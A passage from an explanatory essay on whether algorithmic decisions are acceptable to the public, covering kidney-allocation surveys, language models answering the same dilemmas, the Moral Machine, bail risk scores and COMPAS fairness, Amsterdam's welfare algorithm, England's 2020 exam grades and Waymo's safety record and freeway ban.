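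Nearly all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match, where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. An elderly heavy drinker who was easy to match lost almost nothing, while one with type O blood could lose a great deal. The survey questions did not mention blood type, so participants could not have known that their answers would have this effect. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons in setting the weights.

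### Language models and the same patients

A hospital might ask a language model instead of surveying the public. Dickerson and colleagues gave several models the same 28 choices, running each one 30 times. All the models put the same two kinds of patient at the top and the same two at the bottom as people did. In the middle of the ranking, many gave drinking more weight than age, which people did not. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

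The researchers compared how much answers varied on another set of 14 choices. Minority choices made up about 17 percent of people's answers and between 0.2 and 6 percent of each model's. A doctor who sees a firm recommendation may not realise that many people would have chosen the other patient. This is a danger even though a hospital has good reason to want the same answer each time and it may seem unfair to expect one model to vary as much as a whole population.

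The models rarely chose to flip a coin. Offering other ways to avoid a decision, such as "I need more information", made little difference for most of them. The researchers then trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting new choices from 58 to 77 percent. But a decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78 percent with the same data. For this task, a hospital would gain no accuracy by using the language model instead of the decision tree, which is also easier to inspect.

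Training also made the models choose the coin flip more often, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice. In more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip, the models did not choose it. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose which of two groups a car with failed brakes would kill. The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, fitness, social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

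Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. They also had weaker but clear preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, plus France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for saving high-status characters.

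Visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The site also told them exactly who would die, which a real car could never predict with certainty. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

Noothigattu's team, which included some of the same researchers, nevertheless used the data to build a system that makes decisions. They had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, whom they call voters. For each voter, they estimated how much weight the person gave to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls, executives or dogs in a group. They then averaged the weights across all voters in advance, because a car could not consult 1.3 million models in a split second. In an emergency, the car would use the averages to score each available outcome and choose the highest-scoring one. The researchers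 intend the system only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

The averaged model agreed with a full vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent when there were ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for holding the vote, but this result does not show that the individual models represent the voters well, and each voter had answered only about 14 questions. In a simulation with invented voters and fewer features, the system picked the right winner 84 percent of the time with 30 answers per person and 92 percent with 100.

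*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises the more basic objection that the voting system treats the survey's results as a guide to what cars should do, although the survey's original purpose, according to Edmond Awad, was purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that ethicists have not agreed on any principles that could replace public opinion. That is true, but the lack of an agreed theory does not make a popular view right, as the history of attitudes to interracial marriage shows.

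### Equal treatment as an option

The survey may not even have recorded what people wanted, since Bigman and Gray traced the apparent preference for unequal treatment to its forced choices. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* reports their point that visitors could not choose equal treatment, even though the American constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights endorse it. When Bigman and Gray offered that option in their own studies, people overwhelmingly chose it.

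The Moral Machine researchers replied that the word "equal" had made the option more attractive. They noted that when Bigman and Gray used a less favourable wording in their second study, the share of people choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also described an unpublished part of the Moral Machine that avoided the word by having visitors use a slider to show how much each feature mattered to them.

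Both sides have found that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. People who dislike comparing victims by age may still favour the child if they have to choose. "Equal treatment" is also a vague instruction for a car, since it could mean staying in lane, choosing at random, or saving the larger group whoever is in it. A designer would need to decide whether a feature may count at all before deciding how much it should count, as Freedman's team did.

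### Whose opinions count

Most visitors to the Moral Machine had no special knowledge of road safety and no reason to expect that their answers would control a car. WeBuildAI, a related project that Noothigattu and colleagues describe briefly, consulted people who would be affected by the result. It was a collaboration with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries, should receive each food donation.

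The few dozen voters included donors, staff, volunteers who deliver the food, and representatives of the organisations that receive it. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy. Because these people understood the work and had a stake in it, their agreement is better evidence of social acceptability than a far larger number of clicks from strangers. But such a small group can easily leave someone out. Noothigattu and colleagues do not list the people who eat the food among the voters, although a bad decision may affect them most.

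Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, relied on a crowd instead. It was trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations so that it could judge new situations that users described in their own words. This made it far more flexible than a kidney formula with three features, but it also meant that the designers had no list of features from which to remove race. Members of the public who tried Delphi soon found that some of its judgments changed with a person's race.

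*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* identifies another problem with learning directly from descriptions of cases. Such a system may predict which acts people will call wrong without showing why, and a patient who is refused a kidney deserves a reason. The authors prefer to start from features that people recognise as morally relevant, which makes the model easier to explain but may oversimplify. For example, someone might think that having five children is a reason to give a patient a kidney, unless the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A model that gives each feature a fixed weight cannot represent that view.

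### Majorities that go round in circles

Combining the individual models could cause problems even if each one were accurate. Suppose three voters have to rank three kidney patients. One patient is the youngest, another has waited longest, and the third has small children.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Youngest | Longest wait | Parent |
| Voter 2 | Longest wait | Parent | Youngest |
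| Voter 3 | Parent | Youngest | Longest wait |

Two of the three voters prefer the youngest patient to the one who has waited longest, two prefer the one who has waited longest to the parent, and two prefer the parent to the youngest. So whichever patient gets the kidney, a majority would rather have given it to another patient.

If a committee voted on one pair at a time, whoever set the order of the votes could determine which patient was chosen. If the committee first voted between the youngest patient and the one who had waited longest, the parent would win the final vote. If it first voted between the one who had waited longest and the parent, the youngest would win.

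The Bradley-Terry model cannot produce a circle like this, because it gives each patient a single weight and ranks them by it. With these three voters, it would give all the patients the same weight and predict an even split on every pair, although the real split is two to one. The averaged model for cars always produces a ranking too. Always having a ranking is convenient for an engineer, but it hides a disagreement that a committee would have noticed.

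### Answers that change

Surveys usually ask each person a question once, and the answer may be different a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 percent of the time. If the changes are random, someone who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time will give different answers in any two sessions about a quarter of the time.

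*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar rates, 6 to 20 percent, among 404 people. Models were also worse at predicting the choices of participants whose choices were unstable.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across many voters. Random errors probably would, but Keswani and colleagues found that some people considered fewer features as the sessions went on. If many people simplify in the same way, perhaps because they are tired of the questions, averaging will not remove the effect.

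Other changes may be improvements. When interviewers for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) asked participants for their reasons, two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter. Wide reflective equilibrium encourages this kind of revision, so a designer who treated it as noise would discard the more considered answer. The designer cannot tell from the record of choices alone which kind of change has taken place.

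*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes a way to correct for the poor conditions in which people sometimes make moral decisions. It reports a conversation with a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. The paper describes a hypothetical program, trained on hundreds of the surgeon's earlier judgments, that predicts what he would decide if he were well informed and unbiased. If its prediction differed from his decision, he would have a reason to reconsider.

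They want to extend this to the public by measuring how people's answers change when they learn more and then predicting what everyone would say if fully informed. This would bring the result closer to what people could reasonably accept, but it would also replace the opinions people have expressed with ones a researcher predicts they would have. Someone has to decide which information is relevant and which influences count as biases, and people who disagree with the result may suspect that those decisions produced it.

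### Outvoted minorities and inherited prejudice

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines whether averaging is fair to minorities. An invented example shows why it might not be. Suppose that 80 percent of people care only about a patient's age and 20 percent care only about waiting time. The averaged rule gives age a weight of 0.8 and waiting time a weight of 0.2. The two groups disagree when one patient is younger and the other has waited longer. The minority then gets its way only if the difference in waiting time is more than four times the difference in age, with both measured on a common scale from 0 to 1. If all differences are equally likely, this happens in 12.5 percent of disputed cases, although the minority makes up 20 percent of the population.

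The minority would do even worse if people voted on each case, because it would lose every time. Drawing one voter at random for each case would give the minority its proportional share of decisions, but few patients would want their treatment to depend on a randomly chosen stranger. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because a voter who cares a little about waiting time could pull the average further by answering as if nothing else mattered.

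A rule based on majority opinion will reproduce the majority's prejudices. Noothigattu and colleagues averaged weights that include separate values for executives, homeless people and large men, so a car using them could drive towards a homeless man because visitors to a website valued him less. The researchers themselves ask whether gender and profession should decide who lives. Many of the visitors might well have said no if asked directly, as most participants in the kidney research did when asked about wealth.

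Designers can exclude a feature, such as race, before the survey begins. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) observes that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values no longer accurately describe the culture they came from. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims only to report public opinion. It is not a reason to put race back in, but designers do need an argument for the omission that does not depend on a poll.

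### The German rule on personal features

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, led by a former judge of the country's constitutional court, set a limit of this kind in 2017. According to a summary by iMOVE Australia, its rules for unavoidable accidents forbid "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. In August 2017, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

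Awad and colleagues note that the ban clashes with Moral Machine participants' strong preference for sparing the young. They accept that governments need not follow public opinion, but predict a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the clash may be smaller than it looks, since many people choose equal treatment when it is offered as an option.

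The case for the ban is strongest for gender and disability. A disabled woman could reasonably reject a rule that made every car give her life less weight than her neighbour's, however many people voted for it. Age is harder, because a rule that favoured children would have protected today's pensioners when they were small. Similar reasoning might lead an older patient to accept losing a ventilator to a younger one. But a hospital chooses between patients who all need the same machine, and it knows their ages and can estimate how much each would benefit. A car would have to estimate a pedestrian's age from a camera image, and might steer towards someone who would otherwise have been in no danger.

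Deleting a feature from the list may not enforce the ban. A car that gave weight to walking speed would treat old and disabled people differently without recording their age or health. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* suggests comparing how often black and white patients who are otherwise alike would get a kidney, and correcting any difference. An inspector could test a car's software similarly, using simulated pedestrians who differ only in age or disability.

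A ban also leaves many questions open. According to Awad and colleagues, the German rules neither require nor forbid sacrificing a few people to save many. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using the vote only for questions that legal and ethical principles can't settle. The public could then still have a say in whether a car should protect its passengers or the pedestrians in front of it. Visitors to the Moral Machine only weakly preferred saving the pedestrians, but this preference was about the same in all three clusters of countries.

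## What happened when algorithms were used for bail, welfare, exam grades and driving

Polls and hypothetical scenarios can only suggest how people will treat an algorithm that makes real decisions. American courts, the city of Amsterdam, England's exam regulator and a taxi company have used such systems. In each case, someone compared the system with people, and the public had a chance to react.

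### Bail and the missing outcomes

A bail judge decides whether a newly arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. According to the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, judges use the available information to assess whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that they often get this wrong, releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

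In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to train a program to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. They then simulated a city that jailed the riskiest people first. In the final version, published in 2018, the program could cut crime by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jail about 42 percent fewer people with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, because New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight.

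Such a simulation is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might see two young men with the same record, release the one whose family came to court, and jail the one who threatened a witness in the corridor. The program has only their records, so it may predict that the jailed man would have behaved as well as the released one.

The researchers partly solved this by comparing lenient and strict judges with similar caseloads. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 10. That leaves 80 free, as under the strict judge, so the researchers can compare missed court dates in the two groups without guessing any outcomes. The program's choices would have led to fewer missed court dates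 than the stricter judges' choices. But the method can only test jailing more people, so the figure of 42 percent fewer people in jail still depends on assumptions about defendants whom judges never released.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges treat noise as useful information. Judges may also err on the harsh side because, as the Minneapolis Fed points out, their mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision. If a released man robs someone, the judge may read about it in the newspaper, but nobody learns that a jailed man would have come back to court.

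### Judges who can overrule the score

Courts that adopt risk scores have generally left the decision to the judge, so the simulated gains depend on how judges use the score. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look worse simply for releasing more people. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant facts it lacked and to react less to shocking recent events.

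A court could therefore do better by letting only its best judges overrule the score. It would first have to identify them, which takes many cases per judge, and then bar the other nine out of ten from overruling it.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges began to receive a score predicting future crime. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences, although young people are more likely to reoffend. Many judges think the young are less to blame. A researcher who counts only future crimes will record this leniency as a prediction error, although the judge may have predicted correctly and also considered blame.

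The best-controlled evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial. The judge saw a risk score and its recommendation in some cases but not in others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the score.

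The Wisconsin score is a simple points formula, while Kleinberg and colleagues used a much more flexible program with far more data in New York, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. A court that uses a points formula cannot assume it will get the gains that researchers simulated with a different system.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

The best-known dispute about risk scores was about fairness between racial groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the score had labelled 45 percent of black people and 23 percent of white people higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28 percent of black people and 48 percent of white people low risk.

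The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which statisticians call calibration. Both sides' figures could be right, as an invented example shows. A score sorts 100 people from each of two groups into high and low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Reoffend among those rated high risk | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
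| Reoffend among those rated low risk | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Rated high risk among those who do not reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Rated low risk among those who reoffend | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since in both groups people rated "high risk" have a 60 percent chance of reoffending and people rated "low risk" have a 20 percent chance. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be rated high risk as those in group B.

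The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is unavoidable. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then:

*share of non-reoffenders rated high risk = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)*

For group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60 percent, and for group B 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14 percent. If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if prediction is perfect, so that *v* is 1 and nobody gets a high rating by mistake.

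A court could bring the error rates closer together by setting a higher cut-off for group A. It would then jail some people in group B while releasing people in group A with the same predicted risk. Defenders of calibration find that unfair, but a harmless defendant in group A has good reason to complain about the 60 percent. *p* is also unreliable, because courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more.

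The same arithmetic applies to anyone who sorts people into high and low risk, including human judges, so none of this favours them. Both sides of the dispute compared COMPAS's results for black and white defendants, and neither showed how judges would have done without it. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid supplied a rough human baseline by giving short descriptions of Broward County defendants to amateurs recruited online. Their combined answers were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

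The one large public vote on these algorithms was in California in November 2020, when about 56 percent of voters rejected a 2018 law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. The result only partly reflects voters' views of algorithms, because the bail industry, which would have lost its business, campaigned against the law. Some civil rights groups also opposed it because they distrusted the scores.

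### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare office has to choose which benefit applications to investigate before it pays. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes Smart Check as a tool to help staff choose. The program did not refuse anyone benefits, but an investigation is itself a burden because applicants may have to hand over bank statements or let an inspector into their home.

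The city took unusual care, assessing the program's effects on privacy and human rights and consulting a council of people affected by its welfare policies. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the program used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them a sensitive trait such as nationality. The program was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score.

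The first version was nevertheless biased against migrants and men. The city changed how much weight the program gave to different past cases during training, which reduced the bias in tests. But in a pilot on real applications, the program was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The city could not fix this by removing nationality and sex from the program's inputs, because the program had never used them.

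One possible cause is missing outcome data, which also affects bail research. The city trained the program on past investigations, so it had no reliable outcomes for applications that caseworkers had approved without investigating. A correction that works on the investigated cases may fail on the full range of new applicants. The pilot was also short, and a few wrong flags can change the apparent bias a lot when a group is small.

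The pilot produced no good evidence that Smart Check chose cases better than the caseworkers, who were the human baseline. The Pulitzer Center, drawing on documents the city released to journalists, reports that officials found the system still not "fair and effective". The city stopped using it in 2023. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) brought the story to international attention.

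The clients' council had objected to the project itself before the results were in. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says that the council gave valuable input on the program's design and use, but that its members did not want the city to use an algorithm to look for suspicious applicants. They objected however well the algorithm worked, so removing its bias would not have changed their position.

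Their distrust seems to be common among people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which benefit recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions less than other people did. People not on benefits overestimated the recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right to appeal raised trust only slightly. A city that surveys all its residents could therefore find support for a program that most of the people affected by it would reject.

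Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair, since caseworkers still chose whom to investigate and may also be biased. A full comparison would apply the same tests to their choices. But by the city's own measures, Smart Check was neither fairer nor more effective, though the city had promised both.

### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by the exam regulator Ofqual, explains that students would instead receive a grade based on what they would most likely have achieved. For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, grades were also meant to be comparable with those of earlier years.

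Schools sent the exam boards a proposed grade for each student in each subject, and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. The boards then applied an algorithm that Ofqual had designed. For large classes, the algorithm used the school's results in that subject over the previous few years instead of the proposed grades. It adjusted those results if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students, then assigned the resulting grades in order of rank.

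Suppose a school has 20 history students this year. In past years, 10 percent of its history students got an A, 40 percent a B and 50 percent a C. The teacher proposes 6 As, 10 Bs and 4 Cs. If the students' earlier results are typical for the school, the algorithm awards 2 As, 8 Bs and 10 Cs. The students ranked third to sixth drop from A to B and those ranked eleventh to sixteenth drop from B to C, so half the class gets a lower grade than the teacher proposed.

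Across England, the algorithm lowered 39 percent of the A-level grades teachers had submitted, nearly all of them by one grade, and raised about 2 percent. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, because a handful of past results predicts grades poorly. This helped private schools, which have more small classes.

When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results, it gave roughly 60 percent of A-level students the exact grade they had achieved, with large differences between subjects. The test overstated how accurate the method would be in 2020. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam results. The teacher rankings used in 2020 were bound to contain mistakes.

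Neither human baseline, examiners' marking or teachers' predictions, was very accurate. Ofqual's earlier research on exam marking had found that the chance of receiving the grade a senior examiner would give ranged from about 96 percent in mathematics to about 52 percent in English language and literature. Teachers also tend to be optimistic. In 2016, the economist Gill Wyness found that only 16 percent of university applicants matched their teachers' predictions for their best three A levels, while 75 percent did worse. The 16 percent figure is closer to the algorithm's record than it looks, because a method that is right 60 percent of the time in each subject would get three subjects right about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) if its mistakes were unrelated.

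Critics had raised the main objection in advance. In one of the emails in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), released under freedom of information law, a critic warned that the method would judge students on their school's past and "not on individual merit", and that it would hurt schools that were improving. When the results came out on 13 August, students protested in the streets. On 17 August the government gave way, and students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

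The political argument was partly about class, but the evidence of class bias is less clear than the protesters suggested. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the algorithm adjusted grades by similar amounts across socio-economic groups. At the top grades, the gap between the teachers' grades and the final ones was larger for better-off students, and at lower grades it was larger for poorer students. But group averages can hide harm to individuals, such as a brilliant student at a school where nobody had ever received the top grade.

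As a group, the teachers' grades were almost certainly too high. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* reports Ofqual's finding that they averaged about half a grade above earlier years, and students are unlikely to have improved that much in one year. Awarding the higher of two grades pushed results up further. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38 percent in 2020.

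Teachers can honestly propose higher grades than exams would give. If a student would get a B on a good day and a C on a bad one, a teacher can reasonably propose a B. Exams would give some of these students a C, but no teacher knows in advance which ones. Ofqual also found that most relationships between grades and factors such as school and subject had stayed stable, so there was no sign that teachers as a whole had begun to favour certain groups.

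Nobody can check whether the teachers graded individual students more accurately, because the exams never took place. The case for the reversal therefore rests mainly on acceptability. A student could reasonably object to losing a university place because of how other people at her school had done in other years. Students in later years, who competed for jobs against people with inflated grades, also had a complaint, but they were not among the protesters in August 2020.

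### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, published an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

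| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, crashes per million miles | People, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure means little because it comes from two crashes. After adjusting for city, Waymo still had 67 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. It had 64, while people driving the same miles in each city at the local human rate would have had about 192. Without this adjustment, the overall figure could mislead, because Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix while most of the human miles were elsewhere.

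The hardest part was deciding what to count as a crash. Waymo had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted the doubtful ones against Waymo. Of 372 incidents involving its driverless cars, they kept 64.

These judgments are subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of many of the descriptions. But Waymo's record would still be better than the human one unless the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 128 crashes, roughly 40 percent of all those they dismissed, and an error rate that high seems unlikely.

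The result has other limits. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. About half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the crashes by human drivers, and nobody has the mileage data to adjust for this. The study also provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles.

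Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 271 million miles by June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the rate of 1.27 in the IIHS study. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis spend most of their time. Both adjustments are sensible, and Waymo's cars have lower crash rates than people in either comparison, but the size of the difference depends heavily on these adjustments.

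Hughes (2026) criticizes the comparison in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complaining that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues largely agree. They had to leave out Waymo's competitors, which do not publish how far their cars drive, and they think reading every description by hand will soon become impossible.

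Streetsblog NYC (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, considers the human record far too low a standard. As Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, that record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it doesn't show how well a person could drive. In some of its other research, Waymo compares its software with a sober, attentive driver. It can't make that comparison using real crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

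### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, despite the company's good crash figures. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a highway near San Francisco, where they hit nothing and nobody was hurt. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic.

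The ban is easier to understand because both the IIHS study and Waymo's own comparison exclude freeways. A record of 271 million miles on other roads is therefore weak evidence about safety where the ban applies. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also quotes the regulator's complaint about "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and to repairs that did not work. Such a fault in Waymo's software can affect the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who enters a closed road puts one car at risk.

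Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's figures may not describe its current cars because the company keeps changing the software. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they spread. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety officials, takes nearly the opposite view. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objects that people expect the machines to be flawless but accept the deaths human drivers cause.

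### How safe people want driverless cars to be

Surveys support his description. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans. It asked some how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked others the same about a human ride-sharing driver. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average.

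Shariff and colleagues cite estimates by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

One explanation is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated themselves more highly also demanded more of the car, which makes sense from their point of view, since a car slightly better than the average driver is no improvement for an excellent one.

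Some of this confidence may be justified. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, so nine of the ten are twice as safe as the average. Likewise, if drunk and reckless people cause a large share of crashes, a car that only matches the average would be less safe than most sober drivers. A second survey avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, but the median driver is safer than only about half.

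Overconfidence is only part of the explanation, because people also wanted machines to be safer than other human drivers. In a third study, 1,925 people on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent. The researchers told half of them that most people overrate their own driving. That half then rated themselves lower and accepted less skilled human drivers, but still wanted self-driving cars to be almost as safe as before.

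Shariff and colleagues suggest that a sense of betrayal may add to the demand. In earlier research they describe, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine was safer overall. People seem to find harm worse when it comes from a product that is supposed to protect them, and companies that advertise their cars as lifesavers may strengthen this reaction.

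The surveys asked about hypothetical cars several years ago, and in some places use has since outpaced approval. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most residents doubted its safety. Ardary's *Poll* (2026) reports that people in Texas supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73 percent of Britons were uneasy about them.

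### Why better results did not always win acceptance

Waymo comes closest to having won acceptance by doing better than people, though that acceptance is partial. It has the advantage that passengers choose to ride in it, whereas nobody in Amsterdam chose Smart Check and students could not ask to be graded another way. Part of Waymo's popularity may have nothing to do with safety, since passengers also choose a taxi for its price and convenience.

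It also matters whether people share the algorithm's goal. Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, so a lower crash rate is a good argument for self-driving cars, even to people who dislike the technology. Bail has several goals, as the sociologist Angèle Christin pointed out, and a score that serves one can work against another. In England, Ofqual and the universities cared about keeping grades in line with earlier years, but that gave an individual student no reason to accept a C.

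People also notice some mistakes much more easily than others. Every student whose grade was lowered could find out what the teacher had proposed, and hundreds of thousands of results came out on the same morning. A driverless car's mistake in a construction zone can be caught on video, but the crashes it prevents show up only in statistics, because a pedestrian it didn't hit doesn't know that a human driver might have hit her. Systems that prevent harm will therefore tend to get less credit than they deserve, and systems that reverse a favourable human decision will face anger even if that decision was too generous.

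Finally, governments differed greatly in how much they could compromise. California could take Waymo off freeways and leave it on city streets while the company tried to fix a known fault. Ofqual had no time to fix its algorithm because universities were filling their places that week. The government could either keep the calculated grades or abandon them, and it replaced them with grades that nobody had shown to be more accurate but that gave almost no student a reason to protest.

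## Objections that remain even if the machine decides better

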